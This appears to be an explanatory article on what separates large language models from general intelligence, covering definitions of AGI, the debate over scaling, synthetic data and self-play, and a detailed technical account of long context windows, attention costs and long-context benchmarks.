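# What separates large language models from general intelligence: long contexts, synthetic data and AlphaGo-style self-play

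## What the proposed gaps are and who proposes them

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means an AI with roughly the range of human mental abilities. Researchers have argued for years over whether language models will reach AGI if they are made larger, or whether they lack something that added size can't provide.

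Three candidates for the missing piece recur in that argument: the ability to work with very long inputs, synthetic data and self-play. Synthetic data is training text written by a model or program rather than a person. In self-play, a system creates its own practice by playing against copies of itself, as DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo did, or by setting them tasks. By 2026 commenters more often named learning on the job, memory and reliability.

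### How a language model is trained and used

Text enters a model as tokens, units that average about three quarters of an English word. The model consists mostly of weights, which are numbers set during training, and the largest models have hundreds of billions of them. Given a sequence of tokens, the model uses its weights to compute the probability of each possible next token.

Pretraining is the first and usually the largest phase. The training program takes a passage from an enormous text collection, has the model predict the next token, and compares the prediction with the token that came next. If the model gave that token probability *p*, the penalty is −ln *p*. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives a penalty of about 4.6. A procedure called gradient descent then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have lowered the penalty.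 Repeating this across the whole collection produces a base model, which continues text fluently but is not yet a good assistant.

Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Developers train it on examples of good answers and on human or AI judgments of its own answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes actions that led to a higher reward more likely. According to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, the weights stay frozen after post-training.

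A deployed model uses the same weights for every request, and nothing a user tells it changes them. New information has to go in the context window, which is the most tokens the model can take into account at once, including its own output. If a user pastes in a company's style guide, the model will follow it. This is an example of in-context learning, which means doing a new task from information in the context, with no change to the weights. In a new session, the model can no longer follow the guide unless surrounding software has saved the text and puts it back.

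### Three meanings of AGI

How large a gap seems depends on how AGI is defined, and Fortune (2026) noted in March that no definition is universally accepted.

Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, that AGI means a system with all the cognitive capabilities humans have, and he stressed "all". The system would have to come up with a breakthrough conjecture, not just solve a hard one, or produce a theory of physics on the level of general relativity or a new genre of art. It would also need physical skill. Kantrowitz objected that this sounds like superintelligence. Hassabis disagreed because individual humans have done these things, and he reserved that word for feats beyond any human brain, such as thinking in 14 dimensions.

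OpenAI's Charter instead defines AGI in economic terms. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* quotes the definition as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system meets this definition if it can do most jobs better than people do, without a person directing each step, even if it can't match Einstein.

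The third meaning can be scored. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define an AGI as an AI that has at least the range of mental abilities of a well-educated adult and is at least as good at each. To measure this, they used the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists built from a century of statistical work on cognitive tests. They split general intelligence into ten broad abilities, adapted tests that psychologists give to people, and made each ability worth 10 points out of 100.

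| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

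The best-remembered result is the zero for long-term memory storage. The tests are everyday tasks, such as recalling an address the user mentioned earlier that day, summarising the ending of the previous day's novel draft, or formatting a balance sheet to a standard agreed that week. Hendrycks and colleagues grant that a long context can substitute for this kind of memory, but they class it as a "capability contortion", a strength used to hide a weakness. They argue that it takes too much computation and fails once a task needs days or weeks of accumulated experience.

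The total score is less trustworthy than the profile of scores across abilities. Reynolds (2025) points out in *From Checklists to Clusters* that, under equal weights, a system with 90% on speed and zero on memory storage still gets nine points from the two, though it is hard to call a system generally intelligent if it retains nothing between sessions. Hendrycks and colleagues concede much of this, noting that a system could score 90% overall and still have amnesia.

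*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) changes how scores are averaged so that weak spots count for more. GPT-5's four working-memory results were 100%, 0%, 25% and 50%. Their ordinary average is 43.8%, but their geometric mean, the fourth root of their product, is given as 1.9%. (A true zero would make the geometric mean exactly 0, so the calculation presumably uses a tiny number instead.) For memory storage, both averages are zero because every component is zero. All these scores describe models up to August 2025, and GPT-5 is now several generations old.

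A system could meet one of the three definitions without meeting another. A system with no long-term memory but a big enough context window might do most paid office work, and so satisfy OpenAI's Charter, while scoring zero on a tenth of the Hendrycks profile. A system with a perfect profile could fall well short of Hassabis's standard, because the profile requires only the abilities of a well-educated adult, not Einstein's, and leaves out physical skill.

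### The believer and the sceptic of 2023

The clearest early statement of the argument is *Will scaling work?* (Patel, 2023), a debate between two invented characters that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published on 26 December 2023, nine months after GPT-4's release. The sceptic opens by arguing that there is too little training data. Extrapolating from known trends, the sceptic estimates that training an AI able to write a scientific paper would take about 10^35 arithmetic operations. The most efficient way to use extra computation is to enlarge the model and its training text in equal proportion, so a hundredfold increase in computation calls for about ten times as much text. On the sceptic's figures, the available text falls short by a factor of 100,000. Better algorithms, images and video, and repeated passes over the same text would all help a little, but none of them offers the exponential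 growth that scaling needs.

The believer argues that synthetic data and self-play can work because GPT-4 was already good enough to succeed sometimes. Suppose a model completes a long mathematical proof once in a hundred tries. Reinforcement learning can reward that one success, which lifts the rate to ten in a hundred, then ninety, and by then the developers can set harder problems. The model can be an imperfect judge of its own work, as long as it is better at spotting a bad answer than at producing a good one. Researchers at the big laboratories told Patel they were confident this would work but wouldn't say why. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told him he guessed that data would not hold back progress, but also gave no details.

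The sceptic argued that reinforcement learning draws out abilities that pretraining has already put into the model, and that nobody had publicly shown it adding new ones. The sceptic also saw the need for so much data as a sign of a deeper problem. If a model trained on the equivalent of 20,000 years of human input still reasons poorly, perhaps it isn't generalising at all, and more input won't fix that. The believer replied that humans start with an advantage, since evolution encoded hundreds of millions of years of experience in the genome.

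The sceptic also cited models' poor performance on long tasks. On SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can resolve real issues in software projects by itself, GPT-4 solved 1.7% of the issues and Claude 2 solved 4.8%.

Patel himself gave a 70% chance to reaching AGI by 2040 through scaling together with better algorithms and hardware, and a 30% chance to the sceptic being right. But he thought that without synthetic data or self-play, the models would never get near the performance that the scaling curves imply is possible in principle.

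Parts of this are now out of date. By 2026 the publication Transformer was describing language models as capable of many long, complicated tasks without human oversight, a description that would not have fit GPT-4. Hassabis told Kantrowitz in January 2026 that there was "some truth" in the worry about data running out, but that developers were getting much more from existing data and model designs than people had expected.

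### The lists of 2025 and 2026

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, helped start the era of scaling with AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network. In remarks that Transformer quotes, he calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and says the field has now returned to research, "just with big computers". He argues that the next gains will come from ideas because the scale is already so large, which is a claim about method and doesn't name a missing ability. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, goes further and is building a different kind of model.

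In January, Hassabis named four gaps: continual learning (continuing to learn after deployment, with lasting results and without losing earlier skills), better memory, more efficient context windows, and long-term reasoning and planning. He first said "longer" context windows, then corrected himself mid-sentence to "more efficient", because a brain stores what is important and discards the rest. In April, in Y Combinator's *How to Achieve Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), he again named continual learning, memory and long-term reasoning. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* adds a fourth item to the April list, consistency, since a model that solves difficult mathematics can also make an elementary error in logic or confidently give a wrong answer.

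The list of gaps has barely changed, but Hassabis's forecast for AGI has moved considerably earlier. In January 2026 he still expected AGI in five to ten years. By May he was suggesting around 2030, according to Tom's Guide. In an October interview with WSJ Magazine, which Mint also carried, he put it at two to three years. Tom's Guide attributes part of the change to progress with agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks. It also reports that Hassabis has admitted to choosing some of his urgent language to make governments and economists pay attention, so the exact years are best treated as rough estimates.

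In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Adam Khoja, a co-author of the Hendrycks paper, and Hiscott (2025) sorted the gaps by how hard they would be to close. Their three levels were ordinary research and engineering, a "standard breakthrough" the size of the first reasoning models in 2024, and a "paradigm shift" the size of the pretrained transformer, the design behind today's language models. They expected ordinary engineering to handle vision, hearing, speed, working memory and the invention of false facts. Their confidence about vision went somewhat beyond the evidence, since the best models then did only slightly better than chance at judging whether a video was physically plausible. Continual learning was the only gap they thought needed a breakthrough, and they guessed a standard one would do. Khoja put the chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% at 50% by the end of 2028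 and 80% by the end of 2030.

### The claim that AGI has already arrived

Some people think the question is settled. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that people might look back on the model as the moment AGI was created. This was a personal view. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, and one founder thinks AGI is here* (Horne, 2026) reports that OpenAI does not officially call Astra AGI. Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that AGI had arrived. On the same day, OpenAI's chief scientist urged extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026).

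Huang had already made the claim in March, when the podcaster Lex Fridman proposed his own test: whether an AI could start a technology business and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Fortune (2026) noted that Huang's September post omitted this test.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, objected that Huang had offered neither evidence nor a definition. Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* reports Marcus's view that Astra meets only one or two points of a ten-point list he drew up with the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage. The consultancy Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses the critics of moving the goalposts and observes that several of the ten points look more like superintelligence. The complaint has some merit, because Marcus also co-authored the Hendrycks definition, which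 requires only that an AI match a well-educated adult.

The strongest evidence for Astra comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like environments that an AI must work out without instructions. The nonprofit ARC Prize runs it and defines AGI as the ability to acquire any human skill as efficiently as a human does. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software that passes each turn to the model and controls what carries over to the next. The Standard harness kept only the notes Astra chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness also kept Astra's hidden reasoning from earlier turns and compressed long histories to make them fit. With the Provider Adapter harness, Astra at its "max" effort setting needed fewer moves than the median human on 96% of levels.

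Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* treats it as suspicious that a pre-launch draft gave 98.6% where the final page gave 99.9%. ARC Prize lists those two figures for two effort settings, which probably explains the difference. The gap between the harnesses is more interesting, because the same weights scored about 37 points higher with a harness that carried information forward better. At least in short, closed games, some of the model's apparent deficit comes from the memory around it.

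ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, because its test environments have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike the real world. Astra's results on other tests are mixed. Business Standard reports that it scored 59.3% on a benchmark of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on one for automating multi-step workflows, which makes it doubtful that Astra outperforms humans at most paid work. Live Science reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis found Astra scored no higher than its predecessor on the firm's general index, and did worse at reasoning across large documents.

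By the written definitions, the claim is at best unproven. Astra also no longer stands out, because ARC Prize's *Results* lists models from Google and Anthropic above 97% on the same benchmark by November 2026, though it doesn't state the harness.

### A gap today and a limit on scale

Most of these arguments don't separate the claim that current models lack some ability from the claim that bigger models, with more data and more computation, will never have it. A test can establish the first claim but not, by itself, the second. Several people in this debate have nonetheless inferred a permanent barrier from a poor score.

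The table separates the two. Few commenters state a test that would satisfy them, so much of the last column is inferred from what they say is missing.

| Who | Gap named | Would more scale close it? | What would count as closing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sceptic in Patel | Too little data; no proof that self-play adds ability | No | A model gains abilities it did not have before, from data it made itself |
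| Sutskever, in Transformer | New research ideas | Not by itself | A new training method beats the old one on equal computation |
| Hassabis, in Kantrowitz and Tom's Guide | Continual learning, memory, reasoning, consistency | Probably not; one or two breakthroughs | A deployed model changes lastingly with experience and stops failing at easy problems |
| Khoja and Hiscott | Continual learning above all; also vision and false facts | For most gaps, with ordinary engineering; not for continual learning | A score above 95% on the Hendrycks profile, memory storage included |
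| ARC Prize | Skill in open-ended settings | Takes no position | Human efficiency at any skill, beyond closed games |
| Marcus, in Business Today | Most of his ten points | Not part of this objection | A model meets the full list |

Before ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, its staff expected action efficiency, the number of moves needed to master a new environment, to keep distinguishing people from machines. ARC Prize lists GPT-5.6, from July 2026, at 7.78%, but two months later Astra was past the median human on nearly every level. The July score showed a real gap but not a lasting limit of language models, though nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of the improvement came from scale and how much from new methods.

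Long-term memory storage is a better candidate for a real limit. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the total score on the Hendrycks profile more than doubled, while memory storage stayed at zero. This is to be expected if developers fix the weights before release, because neither a larger model nor more pretraining would make the weights change during use. Scale could still make the limit unimportant if in-context learning became so good that lasting changes were unnecessary, but Hassabis doubts it. He told Kantrowitz that he wants something deeper than keeping a user's data in the context window, a technique that changes the model over time, and that nobody has worked out how to do this yet.

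Some of the disagreement about scale is also about what "scaling" means. Hassabis counts innovation as part of scaling up, and Patel's 70% covered better algorithms as well as bigger computers. Reinforcement learning on automatically checked problems is scaling in this broad sense, but could just as well be research in Sutskever's. Transformer finds little hard evidence that scaling is about to stop working, and describes the case against it as largely a hunch that such a crude strategy can't be enough. The case is stronger than a hunch where someone can point to a mechanism, as with frozen weights, and weaker where the only evidence is a low score on last year's model.

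## How a model reads a long context and what length costs

A model with frozen weights depends on its context window for any new information. The window's maximum length depends on how the model uses earlier text to choose the next token, and on how much memory and computation that takes.

### From 2,000 tokens to a million

Context windows grew from about 2,000 tokens with GPT-3 in 2020 to 128,000 with GPT-4 Turbo in 2023, according to Patel's February 2026 interview with Dario Amodei. Models with downloadable weights reached that length later. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) reports an increase from 2,048 tokens to 4,096. A year later, *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation* (2024) listed Llama 3.1 at 128,000 and Google's commercial Gemini 1.5 Pro at 2 million. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reports windows of a million tokens for its open models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and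 *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (September 2026).

| Model | Year | Window in tokens | Rough equivalent in English words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 2,000 | 1,500 |
| Llama 2 | 2023 | 4,096 | 3,000 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2023 | 128,000 | 96,000 |
| Llama 3.1 | 2024 | 128,000 | 96,000 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2024 | 2,000,000 | 1,500,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2026 | 1,000,000 | 750,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2026 | 1,000,000 | 750,000 |

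Patel's impression that context windows had stayed in roughly the same range since GPT-4 Turbo understates the growth, because Gemini 1.5 Pro's window was already more than 15 times as long. But he has a point about the slow pace, since DeepSeek's newest window is only half the length Google advertised in 2024. These figures are the lengths a model accepts, which can be much longer than the lengths it handles accurately.

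### Attention, step by step

Today's language models are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The two main parts of each layer are attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network, which then processes each token separately.

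To compute attention, the layer multiplies each token's vector by three weight matrices to get three shorter vectors, called the query, the key and the value. Roughly, the query represents what information would help at this position, the key represents what kind of information the token has, and the value is the information itself.

Suppose a text begins "The nurse put the files in the cabinet and locked". To continue it, the model needs something that can be locked. If training has gone well, the query at "locked" will match the key of "cabinet", and the value of "cabinet" will flow into the vector at "locked". (Real models are rarely this easy to interpret.)

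The calculation for one token goes as follows:

1. Take the dot product of its query with the key of every token so far, its own included. A dot product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, so a high score means a close match.
2. Divide each score by √d, where d is the number of entries in a key.
3. Turn the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The softmax function does this by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of the results.
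4. Multiply each token's value by its weight and add everything up.

If three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0 after the division, their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The output is then 0.67 times the first value plus 0.24 times the second plus 0.09 times the third. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the whole procedure is one line:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

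Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing too large. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d. With 128 entries, the undivided scores would typically be around 11 in size, and softmax would put nearly all the weight on one token. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that this made learning slow, because small changes to the model's parameters would barely change the softmax output. A model that generates text also masks later tokens by setting their scores to minus infinity, which gives them a weight of zero.

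Each layer runs several attention calculations, called heads, in parallel. Each head has its own matrices, so different heads can pick up different relationships. The original transformer had 8 heads in each layer. The 70-billion-weight model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) has 80 layers with 64 heads each.

Long texts take so much computation because of the first step. The 10th token needs 10 comparisons and the 1,000th needs 1,000, so reading n tokens takes 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2 comparisons. That is about half a million for 1,000 tokens and about 500 billion for a million tokens, so a text 1,000 times as long needs about a million times as many comparisons. These counts are for a single head, and the Llama 3 model just described has 5,120 heads.

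The rest of the work, such as the feed-forward networks, grows only in proportion to n, which is why the n² growth of attention caused little concern in 2017. "Attention Is All You Need" dealt with translating sentences, and it calculated that attention took less computation than recurrent layers when the text had fewer tokens than a token's vector had entries (512 in the base model). A recurrent layer reads tokens in order and carries a summary forward, so information from the first token has to survive n steps to reach the last. Attention connects any two tokens in one step, but doing this for every pair takes a great deal of computation at a million tokens.

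### The key-value cache

A model writes one token at a time, and computing each new token requires the keys and values of all the tokens before it. A token's keys and values depend only on that token and earlier ones, so they don't change as the text grows. Software therefore computes them once and stores them in memory, in the key-value (KV) cache. This avoids a great deal of repeated computation, but the cache grows with every token.

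Its size is easy to work out. Each token adds one key and one value for every key-value head in every layer. Take a model with 80 layers and 8 key-value heads of dimension 128, which stores each number in 2 bytes:

2 × 80 layers × 8 heads × 128 numbers × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes per token

For a model with the dimensions of the 70-billion-weight Llama 3, the cache for a million tokens takes up about 328 GB. The model's weights occupy about 140 GB at the same precision, so the cache for one conversation of that length would take up more than twice as much memory as the model. It would fill four 80 GB chips and part of a fifth. Many users can share the same weights, but each user with a different text needs a separate cache.

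The calculation uses 8 because Llama 3 has 64 query heads in each layer, and each group of 8 shares one set of keys and values. Without this sharing, known as grouped-query attention, the cache for a million tokens would take about 2.6 TB. *Llama 2* recommends sharing for larger models and reports that it does not degrade performance much.

### How developers lengthened the window

Some of the methods let a model cope with positions it has not met before, and others make long texts affordable.

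Attention by itself ignores word order, because a token's key and value would be the same at any position. Vaswani and colleagues fixed this by adding to each token's vector a pattern of sine and cosine waves that depends on its position, with wavelengths from about 6 tokens to about 63,000. Most current models use a related method called rotary position encoding, or RoPE. It rotates pairs of numbers in each query and key by angles proportional to the token's position, so the dot product of a query and a key depends on how far apart their tokens are. Some pairs rotate quickly from one token to the next, which helps separate neighbours, and others rotate slowly enough to distinguish a distance of 1,000 tokens from one of 50,000.

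In texts longer than those used in training, the slow dials reach angles that did not occur in training. To stretch a window from 32,000 tokens to 128,000, software can divide every position by four, so that token 100,000 gets the angles that token 25,000 used to have. This also moves neighbouring tokens closer together, which makes them harder to tell apart. YaRN and LongRoPE reduce this problem by rescaling some dials more than others. According to *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation*, YaRN extended the window of Alibaba's Qwen2 from 32,000 tokens to 128,000, and LongRoPE extended that of Microsoft's Phi-3 from 4,000 to 128,000. Developers can also slow the dials by raising a constant called the base. The survey *Thus Spake Long-Context Large Language Model* (2025) lists a base of 500,000 for Llama 3.1, compared with 10,000 in the original transformer's formula.

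Rescaling works better if the model is also trained on long texts. *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?* (2024) describes how Meta lengthened Llama 3's context window in six stages, from 8,000 tokens to 128,000. Training sequences often contain several documents packed together, and Meta masked attention between them. The mask made little difference in ordinary pretraining but was important at very long lengths.

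A long sequence may not fit on one chip, so developers split it across several. In Llama 3's training, each chip held one stretch of the text, collected the keys and values from all the other chips, and computed attention for its own stretch. *Context Parallelism for Scalable Million-Token Inference* (2024) applies the same idea to running a trained model. Its example model has 126 layers and 8 key-value heads, so with heads of dimension 128 and 2-byte numbers, the cache for a million tokens would take up about 516 GB. Splitting makes it possible to process such a text but doesn't reduce the total number of comparisons between tokens.

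Reducing that number requires changing attention. Sparse attention compares each token with only some of the earlier ones. The simplest version uses only the most recent r tokens, which cuts the work from n² to r × n. Vaswani and colleagues had already suggested it for long texts. Information from further back then has to pass through several layers to reach the current token.

Linear attention removes the softmax. If the weight on an earlier token is just the dot product of query and key, the sum over all earlier tokens can be rearranged so that the query comes out in front:

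(q·k₁)v₁ + (q·k₂)v₂ + … = q(k₁ᵀv₁ + k₂ᵀv₂ + …)

The part in brackets is a table of fixed size, 128 by 128 for a head of dimension 128. The model adds each new token to this table and needs to store nothing else, so computation grows in proportion to n while memory stays constant. But a million tokens share 16,384 numbers, so the model can no longer look up an individual token exactly. Hybrid models combine different kinds of attention, usually so that a few layers that use more compute can recover detail that the others lose.

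### What DeepSeek saved, and what it gave up

DeepSeek has published its hybrid designs in unusual detail. *DeepSeek-V4* alternates between two kinds of attention layer. In the first kind, the model merges the keys and values of every few tokens into one entry, using a weighted average with learned weights. A small scoring system that needs little compute then picks the entries that best match the current query, and the model runs the full attention calculation only on those. The second kind merges far more tokens into each entry but attends to all of the entries. For each token, the model can therefore use fairly detailed information from a few places in the text along with coarser information from the whole text.

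At a million tokens, the larger model, V4-Pro, needs 27% as much computation per new token as DeepSeek's previous model, V3.2, and 10% as much cache. The smaller V4-Flash needs 10% as much computation and 7% as much cache. DeepSeek also says V4's cache is about 2% the size of the cache in a standard design with 8 key-value heads of dimension 128 and 2-byte numbers, as in the example above. The same reduction would shrink that example's 328 GB cache to under 7 GB.

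*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reduces the main cache to 890 bytes per token, which is a quarter of V4-Flash's and 1/437 of that in DeepSeek's first model. The main cache for a million tokens takes 0.89 GB, plus a small store for the most recent tokens that doesn't grow with the text. Most of the new saving comes from sharing one set of keys and values across groups of layers and storing the main entries in 4-bit numbers. Increasing the context from 4,000 tokens to a million raises the computation per new token by only a quarter.

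The trade-off is that a query in V4 can't attend to a single distant token, only to an average that includes it. In the first kind of layer, it can attend to that average only if the scoring system selects the right entry. A query also couldn't attend to the other tokens in its own unfinished block, so DeepSeek added a sliding window of recent, uncompressed tokens. In V4.1-Flash, some layers also have to reuse the entries that an earlier layer selected.

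It is hard to tell how much accuracy this compression loses. DeepSeek calls the loss from 4-bit storage "marginal" and reports that V4.1-Flash performs better overall than V4-Flash despite its smaller cache. But V4.1-Flash also has almost twice as many weights (552 billion against 284 billion) and was trained on 45 trillion tokens instead of 32 trillion, which could easily hide a loss from compression. Whatever the loss, the memory savings weaken the idea that storage alone will keep context windows near a million tokens.

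### The length a model trains on

In the February interview, Amodei argued that nothing stops longer contexts from working. Developers have to train and serve models at greater lengths, which he called engineering problems. For serving, he pointed to the difficulty of keeping the whole KV cache in the chips' memory.

Patel objected that people report worse performance when contexts get very long. Amodei replied that a model trained at a short context length may perform worse when served at a long one. A developer might still offer the longer window, he said, because it is better than nothing. He was speaking generally and didn't name any models.

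We should expect what he described, because a model learns to use a distance between two tokens from training examples that contain it, and long distances are rare. A training window of 131,072 tokens contains 131,071 pairs one token apart, but only 1,072 pairs 130,000 tokens apart. Because Llama 3 masks attention between documents, even those pairs count only when a single document nearly fills the window, and few documents are that long. *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?* attributes the gap between advertised and usable length to this shortage of long-distance examples. Rescaling the positions gives the model angles it saw in training, but doesn't add examples of long distances.

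In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, from June 2026, Patel takes Amodei's remark as a hint that reinforcement learning on short tasks may not carry over to long ones. If so, practice on many small tasks is less likely to produce an AI able to run a business. Patel admits that he may be reading too much into the remark, and he probably is. Amodei was talking about the number of tokens in a context window, and the shortage of long-distance examples is enough to explain the degradation he described.

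### When longer training windows hurt

If training length is the problem, the obvious answer is to train on longer sequences. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Information Abundance Paradox*, found that this has a cost of its own. (The August 2026 study is also listed as *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*.)

They trained models of 20, 55, 259 and 750 million weights on books from Project Gutenberg, with context windows of 512 to 32,000 tokens. They kept only books of at least 65,536 tokens, so that a longer window always meant a longer stretch of connected text. They trained every model on 10 billion tokens and, for each model size, changed only the window.

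Longer windows improved results at first and then worsened them. Scores on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, and on multiple-choice questions answered without any reference text both peaked at a window of about 2,000 tokens. Next-token prediction in ordinary text peaked at about 8,000. The pattern was the same for all four model sizes. Longer windows also took more computation. Training the 259-million-weight model took 28 hours of chip time with the shortest window and 83 hours with the longest.

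Uzunoglu and colleagues suggest this happens because a model with plenty of relevant text in front of it can lower its penalty by using that text, so training stores less of the information in its weights. In a second, more direct test, they fine-tuned Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion weights on exam questions, each preceded by eight short documents, and varied only how many of the eight came from the subject of the question. Models trained with eight relevant documents scored 2 to 6 points lower than those trained with eight irrelevant ones when later tested without documents. They were also much easier to mislead, with the gap between their accuracy with helpful documents and with misleading ones widening by 18 to 43 points.

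The second experiment is more convincing because the amount of text stayed about the same and only its relevance changed. The pretraining result has another possible cause. Each training step used about a million tokens, split into 2,048 separate passages at the shortest window but only 32 at the longest. The models with long windows may have learned less because each step contained less varied text. Patel had asked Amodei about much the same trade-off, fewer samples for the same computation, but moved on before Amodei could answer.

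The tests were also short. The multiple-choice questions averaged 65 tokens and the SuperGLUE items 135, so they couldn't measure improvement on long texts. Within the next-token tests, the best training window rose with the length of the test passages, from 512 tokens for passages averaging 28 tokens to 8,192 for passages averaging 504. The study shows that training with long windows can reduce a model's ability on short tasks, but not that it does so on long ones.

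Commercial developers also don't usually train at full length from the start. Llama 3's six stages put most of the training at short lengths, which should avoid some of the damage, but perhaps not all. Uzunoglu and colleagues compared long- and short-window versions of Phi-3 and of OLMo 3, another open model family. Both families got their long windows late in training, and the long-window versions did significantly worse in 20 of 23 comparisons.

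We don't know whether the effect persists in models hundreds of times larger. In *Oblivionis*, Shi, Ma and colleagues also found that longer contexts can hurt, but the harm was smaller in larger models. They attribute it to the difficulty of learning to use the extra text. If they are right, more weights and more data should move the turning point to longer windows. If longer contexts hurt because models stop memorising what they can look up, size may not help much. Uzunoglu and colleagues' results suggest this second explanation, since they found the same pattern at all four model sizes, but their largest model has less than 1% as many weights as V4.1-Flash.

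## How accurately models use long contexts

A model can accept a million tokens without using them well. Researchers call the loss of accuracy on longer inputs "context rot", according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 brings one million token context window to Anthropic's flagship*. Accuracy can fall before the window is full. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) tested the open model GLM 4.6 on questions about a set of documents. The model answered 93% correctly at 32,000 tokens, 86% at 128,000 and 38% at 200,000, although its official window is long enough for all three. A model's usable context length depends on the task and on how many mistakes the user can accept, so no single number describes it.

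### Four kinds of test, from easy to hard

The easiest test is called needle in a haystack. The tester hides one sentence, such as "The alarm code is 4417", in a long stretch of unrelated essays and asks the model for the code. That sentence shares words with the question and looks nothing like the text around it, so one good match between a query and a key is enough to find it.

Copying a whole problem out of a long text is harder than the needle test, but even a small model from 2024 can usually do it. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) added essays to exam problems to lengthen them to 30,000 tokens, then asked Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion weights, to copy out each problem. It copied 970 of 1,000 without error. But its accuracy at solving the problems was 24.2 percentage points lower than without the essays.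 A model can therefore find a text and still fail to use it, so a perfect score on the needle test is weak evidence that a model uses long contexts accurately.

OpenAI's MRCR test is harder because the hidden items resemble one another. The model gets a long artificial conversation containing several similar pieces of writing, and an instruction such as "Return the 2nd poem about tapirs" (LLM Stats, *OpenAI-MRCR*). It has to find the poems about tapirs and also keep track of their order. A harder version has eight similar items.

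Aggregation tests require combining facts from all over the input. For example, the question might be which of two labels occurs more often in a long list of entries. No single passage contains the answer, and overlooking a few entries can lead to the wrong one.

Reasoning tests also require the model to work through a series of steps. In GraphWalks, the input is a long list of one-way connections between points, and the model might have to name every point a certain number of steps from a starting point. Each step requires another search of the list, so errors build up. A model that finds the right connection 95% of the time will complete a five-step path only 77% of the time.

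### Gradual declines and cliffs

*ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combined all these harder kinds of test with more practical ones, such as answering questions from documents, understanding code and remembering long conversations. It tested 26 models at eight context lengths, doubling from 8,000 tokens to a million.

The score for each skill is the average height of a curve of score against text length. Because each test length is double the last, half of the range lies between 512,000 and a million tokens. A model that scores 80 up to 512,000 tokens and 40 at a million gets about 70. The overall score combines three groups of tests using a harmonic mean, which penalises a weak group more than an ordinary average would. One group uses texts at their original lengths, so its score is the same in both columns below, which makes the overall loss look smaller than the loss on the other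 two groups.

| Model | Score, 8,000 to 128,000 tokens | Score, 8,000 to 1 million tokens | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.1 | 70.5 | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.6 | 67.8 | 9.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8 | 68.5 | 12.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 71.6 | 59.1 | 17.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.7 | 58.2 | 21.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.9 | 51.8 | 25.8% |
| GLM-4.7, without reasoning | 39.9 | 15.8 | 60.5% |

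Most models lost a similar amount each time the context length doubled, up to 128,000 tokens, but diverged after that. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash lost only 5 to 15 points between 128,000 and a million tokens. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 12 points between 128,000 and 256,000 alone, and GLM-4.7 fell from 30.1 to 7.0 over the same range.

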